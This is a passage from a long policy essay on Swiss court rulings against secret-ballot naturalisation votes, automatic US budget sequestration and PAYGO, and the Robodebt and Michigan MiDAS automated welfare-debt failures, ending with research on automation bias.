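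The Bundesgericht rejected this reasoning on 9 July 2003. The judges held that people who vote on an application exercise state power, so the constitution's ban on discrimination binds them as it binds officials. The freedom to vote entitles citizens to an honest count, but not to have an unlawful result recognised. The judges also saw no reason to require stronger proof of discrimination by voters than by officials. If anything, the standard of proof should be lower for voters, because thousands of people voting in secret leave no direct evidence of their motives.

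The judges therefore looked at the pattern of results. Voters had accepted an Italian who had lived in Switzerland since his birth in 1980, but rejected two applicants from the former Yugoslavia who were born in Lucerne in 1979 and 1981. They had also rejected the Hungarian applicant, who had the longest residence of all. Jobs, incomes and family circumstances did not differ enough between the Italians and Yugoslavs to explain the result. The court concluded that origin had decided the vote and set aside the canton's decision. It left the canton and the municipality to find a lawful procedure, and did not grant the applicants citizenship itself.

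On the same day the court ruled on a proposal to introduce such ballots in the city of Zurich. The Swiss People's Party, the country's main right-wing party, had launched an initiative for them, and the authorities had declared it invalid. In the Bundesgericht's *129 I 232* (2003), the argument against the ballots goes as follows:

1. Naturalisation settles the legal status of one person after an examination of that person's case. It is therefore an application of law, even though nobody has a right to become Swiss.
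2. Anyone whose status an authority decides in this way has a right to be heard, which includes a right to reasons for a refusal. Wide discretion makes reasons more necessary, because they force the authority to check its own thinking.
3. Applicants also have a right to protection from discrimination. A bare result seldom shows why voters rejected somebody, so without reasons a court has nothing to test and the protection may be worthless in practice.
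4. Voters in a secret ballot cannot give reasons, so such ballots are unconstitutional.

The judges considered several ways to keep the procedure. Officials could supply reasons after the vote, but they would be guessing at thousands of people's motives, and the vote's validity would depend on whether they could think of a respectable explanation. The leaflets could omit anything that invites discrimination, but that would include even the applicants' names, and voters could then only express general trust or distrust in the officials who had vetted the applicants. Fuller leaflets would help voters judge, but in Zurich that meant sending details of applicants' income, wealth and family life to about 100,000 voters, which the court considered a disproportionate invasion of privacy.

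The Emmen ruling shows that an appeal can sometimes succeed even when voters gave no reasons for their decision. That appeal depended on voters having decided 23 applications on one day, with results that split almost perfectly by origin. A lone applicant would have had no such pattern to cite as evidence. The five applicants who won their appeal had waited more than three years.

The cantons reacted quickly. Lucerne removed the ballot from Emmen's municipal rules, and Schwyz moved its decisions to citizens' assemblies (Hirter 2024, *Bundesgerichtsurteil vom 9. Juli zu Urnenabstimmungen über Einbürgerungen*). Emmen's voters later gave the task to an elected committee of nine. The 2003 rulings had left open whether assemblies could go on voting by a show of hands, and in *130 I 140* (2004) the Bundesgericht allowed this in Schwyz for the time being. In later cases, the court looked for an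 assembly's reasons in what people had said before voting, so if nobody had spoken, the decision usually had no reasons.

### What changed when councils decided

The rulings and the cantonal laws that followed forced about 600 municipalities to transfer these decisions from citizens to elected councils. Hainmueller and Hangartner used this change as a natural experiment in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019). They calculated the share of eligible foreigners naturalised each year in about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009, including many that did not switch. They then estimated how much this rate changed when a municipality switched, accounting for lasting differences between municipalities and nationwide changes from year to year.

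Under popular votes, the naturalisation rate averaged 2 per cent a year. Switching to a council raised it by 1.2 percentage points, or about 60 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 79 per cent). The rise was similar whether citizens had previously voted by secret ballot or in an assembly.

Several checks suggest that the switch caused the jump. In the five years before it, naturalisation rates in the switching municipalities had not been diverging from those in the other municipalities. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so a sudden wave of better applicants cannot explain the jump. People married to Swiss citizens can apply by a separate route, where federal officials make the decision, and their naturalisation rate did not change.

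But the switch replaced voters with politicians and also required those politicians to give reasons that a court could review. Hainmueller and Hangartner believe the second change mattered more. Of the 37 municipal secretaries they interviewed who discussed why rates had risen, 25 said the council's duty to justify a rejection played a major role. Rates rose most for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia, and in places where the Swiss People's Party was strong. The switch made almost no difference where the party was weak.

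Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that this pattern counts against the simpler explanation that councillors are more tolerant than voters. The party's share of council seats closely followed its share of the vote, so hostile electorates tended to have hostile councils. And if councillors were generally more tolerant, naturalization rates should have risen by similar amounts everywhere. This last step is open to doubt, because tolerant councillors would also make the most difference where voters had been rejecting many people and there were more rejections to prevent.

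Hainmueller and Hangartner's most direct test concerns appeals in the cantons of Bern and Zurich from 2004 to 2010. After a year with many successful appeals, councils' naturalisation rate was about 40 per cent above its average. Unsuccessful appeals had no such effect, which suggests that councils were responding to the courts and not just trying to avoid appeals. Where citizens still voted, Hainmueller and Hangartner found no significant response to appeals. However, they had only 35 such municipalities, and their estimate is so imprecise that the response could have been as large as the councils'.

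They also report that municipalities that did not switch saw no unusual rise around the time of the rulings. This counts against the view that the duty to give reasons is enough by itself, since from 2003 that duty applied to every refusal, whoever made it. Perhaps the older councils had already been careful, while assemblies carried on as before because no individual voter had to defend the result. If so, reasons and appeals probably mattered a good deal, but only where identifiable people had to write the reasons down and answer for them. The data cannot show how councils would have behaved if they could have refused people without giving reasons.

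### The case for letting citizens choose

Critics of the rulings thought the judges had misunderstood what citizenship is. Rutz (2003), in *Richterstaat contra Demokratie*, argued that foreigners in Switzerland already enjoy full human rights, so refusing them citizenship takes none away. He held that the people, as the highest lawmaker, must be completely free to decide whom to admit. He also thought the court contradicted itself by denying any right to citizenship while striking down refusals. Rainer Schweizer, a law professor at St Gallen, maintained that the law did not require secret ballots to be fair, according to Swissinfo's *Federal Court says democracy has its limits*.

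A serious argument for these ballots is that new citizens gain a share of power over everyone else, so existing citizens have an interest in who joins them. The Athenian assembly also voted on naturalisations by secret ballot. A council that fears a lawsuit may approve someone it has good but hard-to-prove reasons to refuse.

The charge of contradiction is less convincing. Nobody has a right to a particular job either, but an employer still may not reject applicants because of their race. The lawyer Ulrich Zimmerli gave a democratic answer in the title of his reply to the critics, *Die vom Volk erlassene Verfassung gilt auch für den Souverän* (2003), which means that the constitution the people enacted applies to the people too. Swiss voters had adopted the ban on discrimination, and they could change it.

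An initiative by the Swiss People's Party gave voters the chance to overrule the court. It would have let each municipality choose its own procedure, including secret ballots, and would have barred appeals against the outcome. Année Politique Suisse records that voters rejected it on 1 June 2008 by 1,415,249 to 804,730, or about 64 per cent to 36. Only the canton of Schwyz, which has a long tradition of such ballots, voted in favour. In a poll that year, 47 per cent of voters agreed that the Swiss people must be able to decide on naturalisations. Some of them may have supported the popular vote but opposed losing the right to appeal.

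Federal law now requires reasons for refusing a citizenship application, a duty the legal scholar Daniela Kühne dates to 1 January 2009. Rejected applicants can also appeal to at least one independent court, according to the federal legal guide Rechtsratgeber Rassismus.

### General rules and named individuals

In the Zurich ruling, the Bundesgericht said that cantons and municipalities remain free to hold referendums on the law that sets the conditions for naturalisation, but may not hold a secret ballot on whether a particular person becomes a citizen. The judges reasoned that legislation potentially affects all citizens alike, whereas a vote on an application directly decides one person's legal position. This reasoning fits tax law better than naturalisation law, because existing citizens will never have to meet the conditions for naturalisation.

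A better reason for the distinction is that a court can test a rule without knowing why anyone voted for it. If Emmen had adopted a rule against naturalising Yugoslavs, a court could have struck it down. Voters deciding on names could follow the same rule without writing it down. A general condition, such as a minimum level of German, applies equally to Italians and Yugoslavs, and an applicant who fails it can dispute the finding, an opportunity the generals condemned together after Arginusae did not have.

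Voters are no kinder when they vote on rules instead of individual applicants. Hainmueller and Hangartner cite psychological research showing that people tend to judge individuals more favourably than the groups they belong to, so they expect votes on whole groups to be harsher. In September 2004, according to Swissinfo's *Emmen puts citizenship battles to rest*, Swiss voters rejected proposals to ease naturalisation for the children and grandchildren of immigrants. That decision affected far more people than all of Emmen's ballots combined.

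A rule cannot settle every citizenship application in advance. An official or a program can check twelve years of residence against a register, but somebody has to judge whether the applicant is integrated. Ordinary citizens can still make that judgment, provided they explain a refusal. In Emmen, voters elect a nine-member committee to decide applications, and its members must give reasons when they turn someone down.

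## Automatic budget cuts in the United States

A fixed rule seems better suited to a budget than to a citizenship application, because a budget consists of numbers. Since 1985 the US Congress has several times ordered spending cuts in advance, to take effect if the government misses a target, a process called sequestration. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2025) defines it as the "automatic cancellation of previously enacted spending", mostly by a uniform percentage across non-exempt programmes. The president signs the order but has almost no say over the amounts, so the signature involves little review.

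### The 1985 formula

The Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after the three senators behind it, set a maximum federal deficit for each year. The limit began at $171.9 billion for 1986 and fell to zero in 1991. The Act left Congress and the president to agree on how to reach these targets, and required cuts if they failed.

*Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), also from the Congressional Research Service, describes the procedure. Each August, the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president, and the Congressional Budget Office, which works for Congress, forecast the deficit for the budget year starting in October. If the average of their forecasts exceeded the target by more than $10 billion, or by any amount in the first and last years, they calculated a cut for each programme. The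 Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, reviewed their figures and sent a final version to the president, who had to order those cuts. Congress then had until mid-October to pass savings of its own, and it could suspend the targets in a recession.

Suppose the target is $100 billion and the forecast is $130 billion. The excess is larger than the margin, so the law requires a cut of the full $30 billion, half from defence and half from everything else.

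| In billions of dollars | Defence | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 300 | 700 |
| Exempt, such as Social Security pensions and interest on the debt | 150 | 500 |
| Medicare, which can lose at most 2 per cent | none | 100, which yields 2 |
| Remaining spending open to cuts | 150 | 100 |
| Savings still to find | 15 | 13 |
| Uniform cut | 10 per cent | 13 per cent |

The same saving would have cut every programme by 3 per cent if it had been spread over the whole $1,000 billion. Each exemption deepens the cuts to other programmes and gives the defenders of exempt programmes less reason to negotiate.

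In the first real calculation, in January 1986, the average deficit forecast was $220.5 billion, which was $48.6 billion over the target. The Act limited that year's cut to $11.7 billion, or 4.9 per cent for defence programmes and 4.3 per cent for others. Penner (1986), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate that both figures would have been above 20 per cent without the limit.

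### Judgement in the arithmetic

The two offices disagreed about a $51.7 million interest payment on bonds for Washington's public transport. The Congressional Budget Office considered it exempt because the government had guaranteed the bonds. The president's office agreed that it ought to be exempt but thought the Act did not allow this. The Act required them to average their differences, so they took the midpoint between cutting the payment and exempting it, "even though the result is not consistent with either of our views", as Penner put it.

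The Comptroller General, Charles Bowsher, settled the matter by exempting the payment from the cuts. In the General Accounting Office's *Budget Reductions for FY 1986* (1986), he also added $6.3 billion of unspent defence money that the two offices had left out of the calculation. This increased the defence cuts by $309 million.

Other results followed from the text but made little sense. The Panama Canal Commission lost operating money, but a treaty gave any canal surplus to Panama, so the cut would enrich Panama without reducing the deficit. Unemployed railway workers lost benefits because the Act's list of exempt unemployment schemes omitted theirs, probably by accident. Members of Congress kept their full salaries because the Act defined budget accounts by reference to a document that did not list those salaries.

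Penner called these problems relatively minor, and Bowsher's corrections did not change the overall percentages. The economic forecasts mattered more, because slower growth means lower tax revenue and a larger deficit. In September 1986 the General Accounting Office (1986) expected growth of 2.8 per cent for 1987, the Congressional Budget Office 3.2 per cent and the president's office 3.7 per cent. When the projected deficit was near the threshold for cuts, the choice of forecast could decide whether any cuts happened. Officials could also influence the result by selling assets or by delaying payments until after the August forecast.

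### Bowsher v. Synar

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the Act, sued within hours after President Reagan signed it. A union of Treasury employees sued as well, because the cuts had suspended a cost-of-living increase for its members. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices found the Comptroller General's role in the procedure unconstitutional.

Chief Justice Burger wrote for five justices. He reasoned that the Constitution lets Congress make laws but not carry them out, and that once Congress has passed a law, it can control its execution only by passing another. Congress therefore cannot keep the power to remove an official who executes laws, except by impeachment. But a 1921 statute let Congress remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty, which Burger thought broad enough to cover almost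 any disagreement. So if applying the budget-cut formula counted as executing the law, the Comptroller General could not do it.

Burger rejected the argument by the Act's defenders that the Comptroller General's job was "essentially ministerial and mechanical". The Comptroller General had to judge facts about the economy and interpret the Act to determine which calculations it required, and his answers bound the president. In Burger's view, interpreting a law to put it into effect is what execution means.

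Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Marshall, agreed with the result but for a different reason. He considered the Comptroller General an agent of Congress who was making national policy, which Congress may do only by passing a law. He argued that the Comptroller General's powers were undeniably important unless one thought the nation's economic future safe with "a mindless bank of computers".

Justice White dissented. He accepted that the work involved executing the law but saw little discretion in it, because Congress had written precise criteria to minimize policy choices. He thought a nonpartisan official independent of the president was a sensible choice for such a task. He also considered the threat of dismissal remote. Dismissal required a joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and Congress had never threatened to remove any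 of the six people who had held the office. Justice Blackmun, also dissenting, would have struck down Congress's unused removal power and kept the budget law.

None of the justices described the work as clerical, but they disagreed about how much judgement it involved and who could be trusted with it. White's concern turned out to be reasonable. The House had wanted the Comptroller General involved because it suspected the president's budget office of bias. The ruling ended the review by the Comptroller General, who had found the missing $6.3 billion, and in 1987 Congress repaired the Act by giving the president's budget office the final calculation. The Congressional Budget Office still publishes its own figures, but its *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013) notes that the president's budget office has "sole authority" to determine whether a breach of the spending limits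 requires cuts.

### What became of the cuts

Keith (2004), in *Budget Sequesters*, lists the five occasions from 1986 to 2002 on which automatic cuts took effect, at least for a time.

| Budget year | Planned saving | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | Achieved in full |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | In force for two months, until a budget agreement replaced it |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | Reduced by a later law to about $4.6 billion |
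| 1991, international programmes | $191 million | Triggered by a drafting error and cancelled five months later |
| 1991, domestic programmes | $1.4 million | Achieved: $13 from every million |

In the three years when the deficit targets led to cuts, the actual deficit still exceeded the target by about $60 billion on average. In 1987, Congress also raised the 1988 target from $108 billion to $144 billion and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

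In autumn 1990 the president's office forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion against a target of $64 billion. The formula required cuts of 34.7 per cent in defence and 31.6 per cent elsewhere. Under that threat, President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. Under the 1985 Act, a recession or a rise in the cost of existing programmes could push the deficit above the target and trigger cuts even if Congress had done nothing. The new law instead applied limits to the money Congress voted each year and to new laws on taxes and benefits, which lawmakers could control.

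### The cuts that nobody was supposed to want

In May 2011, former senator Phil Gramm told a Senate hearing that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". The threat of automatic cuts was meant to force a compromise. Three months later Congress tried the same approach in the Budget Control Act, which raised the limit on federal borrowing and aimed to reduce deficits by at least $2.1 trillion over ten years. Of that total, $917 billion was to come from caps on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year (Labonte and Levit, *The Budget Control Act of 2011*, 2011). A joint committee of both houses was to find at least $1.2 trillion more.

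If Congress did not pass such a bill by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would make up the difference from 2013, half of them in defence. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sequestration under the Budget Control Act of 2011*, a guide from Democrats on the House Budget Committee, calls the cuts "a last resort designed to encourage the Committee" to compromise. The joint committee deadlocked and made no proposal.

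The Government Accountability Office, as the audit office was now called, checked the calculation in *March 1 Joint Committee Sequestration for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013). The formula started from $1,200 billion and subtracted the committee's savings, which were zero. Taking off 18 per cent for lower interest payments left $984 billion, or $109.3 billion a year over nine years. In January 2013 Congress postponed the cuts by two months and reduced the first year's amount by $24 billion. On 1 March President Obama ordered the remaining $85.3 billion in cuts.

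Non-exempt discretionary spending fell by 7.8 per cent in defence and 5.0 per cent elsewhere. Medicare lost 2 per cent, or $11.3 billion. Social Security, Medicaid and food stamps were exempt.

This formula left officials much less to decide than the one in the 1985 Act, because it was triggered by the absence of a bill rather than an economic forecast. The president's office still had to determine which accounts could be cut and how much unspent money the Defense Department held. The Government Accountability Office confirmed the arithmetic but did not examine whether the right accounts had been exempt, as agreed with the House committee that had requested the check.

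Congress later loosened the Act's limits on discretionary spending. In the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act*, the caps for 2018 rose from $1,065 billion in the 2017 edition to $1,208 billion in the 2018 edition, after a new budget law. By the 2019 edition, Congress had loosened the limits for every year from 2013 to 2021, after which they expired.

The cuts to mandatory spending, which flows from standing laws such as the one that created Medicare, have lasted much longer. They were due to end in 2021, but Congress has repeatedly extended them, and they now run to 2032, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Report to the Congress on the BBEDCA 251A Sequestration* (2025). A 2013 budget deal gave up immediate savings by raising the discretionary caps for two years, and promised savings a decade later by extending the mandatory cuts.

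### Statutory PAYGO

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, or Statutory PAYGO, requires that new laws on taxes and mandatory spending together do not increase the deficit. The president's budget office averages their estimated cost over five years on one scorecard and over ten years on another. If a year's laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, the five-year scorecard shows a debit of $2 billion a year and the ten-year scorecard shows $4 billion. If either scorecard shows a debit for the coming budget year when Congress ends its annual session, the president must order cuts in mandatory spending to cover the larger of the two debits. Medicare can be cut by at most 4 per cent, and Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and veterans' benefits are exempt.

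No president has had to issue such an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts 82 laws from 2010 to 2025 whose costs were wholly or partly excluded from the scorecards. These exclusions kept $10.2 trillion off the ten-year scorecard. Some fell under exceptions in the 2010 Act, such as those for emergencies, but about three-quarters of the sum came from clauses that Congress wrote into later laws. Five other laws set existing balances to zero, removing another $6.8 trillion. Both tax cuts and spending programmes benefited.

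Congress has also postponed debits before cancelling them. In December 2021 it moved the 2022 debits to 2023, and a year later it moved the 2023 and 2024 debits to 2025. In December 2024 it erased the balance (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

The largest debit came from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would require $415 billion of cuts in the first year. That was more than all the spending open to cuts, so the actual cuts would have been about $165 billion, including $45 billion from Medicare, according to *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits.

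Republicans had passed the law through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but restricts what a bill may contain. A clause cancelling the PAYGO cuts might have broken those restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits* reported that the waiver therefore needed 60 of the 100 senators, and that Congress put it into a November government funding bill, which needed 60 votes anyway. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) recorded that the year's laws would have produced a debit of $529 billion. It then entered the balance as zero and concluded that no order was necessary. In September the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider revising, replacing or repealing the Act.

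### Promises that their authors can undo

Automatic execution makes a promise more credible only if its maker cannot easily withdraw it. Congress can withdraw any of these promises by passing another law, so on one view the rules bind very weakly. Lawmakers who expect a waiver have little reason to find savings, and PAYGO's record suggests that they do expect one.

The waivers are only the visible part of that record, though. Keith reports that in many years after 1991 Congress avoided cuts by staying within the limits, and nobody can count the bills that sponsors trimmed or dropped for this reason. An automatic rule also shifts the need for a majority from those who want a cut to those who want to stop it. In 2013 opponents of the cuts could not agree on what should replace them, so most went ahead. Both parties have found it easy to cancel PAYGO's cuts, which fall partly on payments to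 doctors and hospitals for treating older people.

On the other view, such rules are tolerable because Congress can repeal them, and Cleon's preference for bad laws that never change would be dangerous here. The legislators who wrote the rules often did not want the cuts to happen, and the formulas cut programmes regardless of whether they are valuable or wasteful. If Congress had been unable to intervene, a drafting error would have cost international programmes $191 million in 1991, and in 2026 the formula would have taken nearly all the money subject to it. There is also a democratic argument for repeal, since Americans who elect a new Congress expect it to decide on the budget, whatever its predecessors promised.

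This is a convincing reason to keep a power of repeal, but not to make it as easy to use as it was in 2025. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *The Office of Management and Budget's Sequestration Report* called the cuts planned for 2013 "blunt and indiscriminate", yet warned that overturning them without other savings would also damage confidence in lawmakers. The 1987 and 1990 agreements replaced the automatic cuts with other measures, but the 2025 waiver did not. The waiver was also a clause in a bill to keep the government funded, so members of Congress never had to vote on it separately. Congress could require a separate vote on every waiver, which would make repeal harder but still possible, though a later Congress could remove that requirement too.

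## Automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both used software to accuse people of taking welfare benefits they were not entitled to. Congress can see and cancel the cuts a budget formula makes to whole programmes, but when a formula applies to individuals, each person sees only their own result and may not suspect that thousands of others received the same one. The software in both cases carried out laws and government programmes rather than the result of a referendum. The cases still give direct evidence on removing human reviewers from public decisions, because the software took over work that staff had done. In Michigan, staff also handled some of the cases while the computer decided the rest.

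### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on unemployment or student benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and their payments shrink as their earnings rise. Employers separately report each worker's annual pay to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared these figures for years before Robodebt. According to the overview of a later Royal Commission's findings, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to pick out about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. An officer checked the file and contacted the person. If that did not explain the mismatch, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after these checks.

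Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The department now sent people the annual earnings figure and told them to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, simply confirmed the figure, or gave an explanation the system did not accept, software spread the earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. It then recalculated their benefits from these averages and claimed back the difference, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

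But the law based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Averaging made a student who worked full time until term began, and then claimed a benefit, appear to have earned wages all year. The mistake tended to go against claimants, because people claim benefits when they earn little, and averaging moved wages from their better months into those periods. Victoria Legal Aid points out that the method was accurate only for people whose income never varied, while most of the people it was used on received benefits that typically go to casual workers and students.

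Deanna Amato, one of them, worked at a Melbourne café throughout the 2011–12 tax year. She began full-time study in February 2012 and received a student benefit from April. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) shows how the department calculated her debt, in Australian dollars.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Earnings the café reported for the year | $24,811 |
| Divided by 366 days | $67.79 a day |
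| Multiplied by 14 | $949.05 a fortnight |
| Supposed overpayment, 21 March to 26 June 2012 | $2,924.28 |
| Penalty | $291.10 |
| Total demand | $3,215.38 |
| Overpayment according to her actual pay | $1.48 |

The letters went to an address she had left in 2014. In September 2018 the government took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87, and she learned why from her accountant four months later.

By 2018 the department assigned an officer to cases like Amato's, so her debt was not fully automatic. The officer ticked boxes to confirm a check of her records, rang her twice and left messages. But the department instructed officers to treat the averaged figure as accurate enough if they could not reach the person. It also barred them from using the earnings Amato had reported in 2012 unless she confirmed them in conversation. When Amato rang in February 2019, another officer reviewed the debt and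 found that the calculation wrongly included a fortnight for which she had received no benefit. Correcting this reduced the debt to $2,504.42, but the officer did not change the averaging.

After she sued, the department wrote to the café and her bank, and both replied within two weeks. The replies showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 in two others. These two inquiries revealed more than all the earlier reviews, and officers had routinely made such inquiries before 2015.

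### The Royal Commission and the compensation

The Australian government asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In November 2019 it conceded in Amato's case that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt, and in 2020 it agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts.

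Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence. In her July 2023 report, she called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The next year's cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

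When the online system opened fully in September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. Its trials had shown that only about 40 per cent of people got in touch. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system, according to the Tasmanian Times reprint.

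*Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, in Information Age, begins its discussion of the automation with the removal of staff, which the commission considered a key factor in the harm. But people elsewhere in government noticed the problem. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears benefit disputes, repeatedly set debts aside because an average could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those cases, did not appeal, and went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants could not easily cite them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that its rules reflected the law.

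The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains part of that failure. The Commission found that one official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another, Mark Withnell, intentionally misled Social Services staff while the cabinet proposal was being prepared. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The first false debts may have been an unintended error, but "error" does not describe the later years, when senior officials kept the scheme running despite strong reasons to doubt it.

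A class action settlement in 2021 provided about $112 million on top of the refunds. The commission then published documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and these supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, with another $475 million in compensation and up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. People who had repaid money can take a fixed $1,750, and anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment. Relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to a death and they became mentally ill as a result.

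About 125,000 people have registered. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost at more than $2.4 billion, which appears to include the cancelled debts. The government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion. Payments should begin before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, and individual assessments will take until mid-2028.

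### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. Unlike Robodebt, which issued debts, MiDAS also issued findings of fraud. According to *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, a Michigan court ruling, the software searched for discrepancies in the records of anyone who had received unemployment benefits in the previous six years. When it found one, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If the person did not answer within ten days, the system found fraud by default, according to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the agency could take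 it from wages and tax refunds.

Failure to reply was weak evidence of fraud, since some people had stopped claiming benefits years before and no longer checked the online accounts where the agency left its messages. The agency also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fund receiving penalties and interest had grown from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and that legislators had just taken $10 million from it to balance the state budget.

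The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later rechecked its old cases. The computer had decided some of these alone, and had flagged others as suspicious and passed them to an investigator. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures.

| | Computer alone | Computer, then staff |
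|---|---|---|
| Cases rechecked | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Fraud findings reversed | 85 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The agency measured both rates by reviewing cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and nobody had appealed. It checked whether it had overpaid the claimant and, if so, whether the claimant had intended fraud. A better-known figure of 93 per cent comes from an earlier partial review, in which the agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

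A claimant could still owe money after a reversal. The agency maintained that most of these people had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. It was also judging its own work, and it left out the 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal.

Cases involving staff had a much lower error rate, but it is hard to know how much of the difference was due to staff, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random. If the computer referred the most suspicious cases to staff, more of those claimants would have been guilty regardless of who reviewed them.

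Even when staff had been involved in the original finding, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reversed more than two in five fraud findings on review. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the 6,872 reversals in this group by May of that year. In 72 per cent of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a three-month quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed to be unemployed. This was Robodebt's mistake over a shorter period, and investigators had accepted it. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Many employers did not, so some of the reversals may have cleared people who had cheated. In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new.

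Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but only about 3,000 share the money. The main reason is a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling. It limited the case to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

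These failures don't make a good case for returning to paper files. Steve Gray, a law professor who represented people accused by MiDAS, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could be a good thing in itself, because computers are cheaper and more consistent. Officials can also misread the law without software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that Centrelink had unlawfully spread people's income across benefit fortnights from at least 2003 to 2020, a practice separate from Robodebt and much older. Software made this kind of mistake easy to repeat, and Robodebt removed the inquiries that might have exposed it in each case.

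### Why human review often fails

Requiring a person to approve every automatic decision is an obvious remedy that may not work. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this sort in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to use faulty systems. If something goes wrong, the clerk who approved the output gets the blame, despite not having chosen the system or being able to fix it. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that their form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow it.

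Much of his evidence concerns automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid.

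Automated suggestions can mislead professionals too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure dropped from 80 per cent to 20 per cent.

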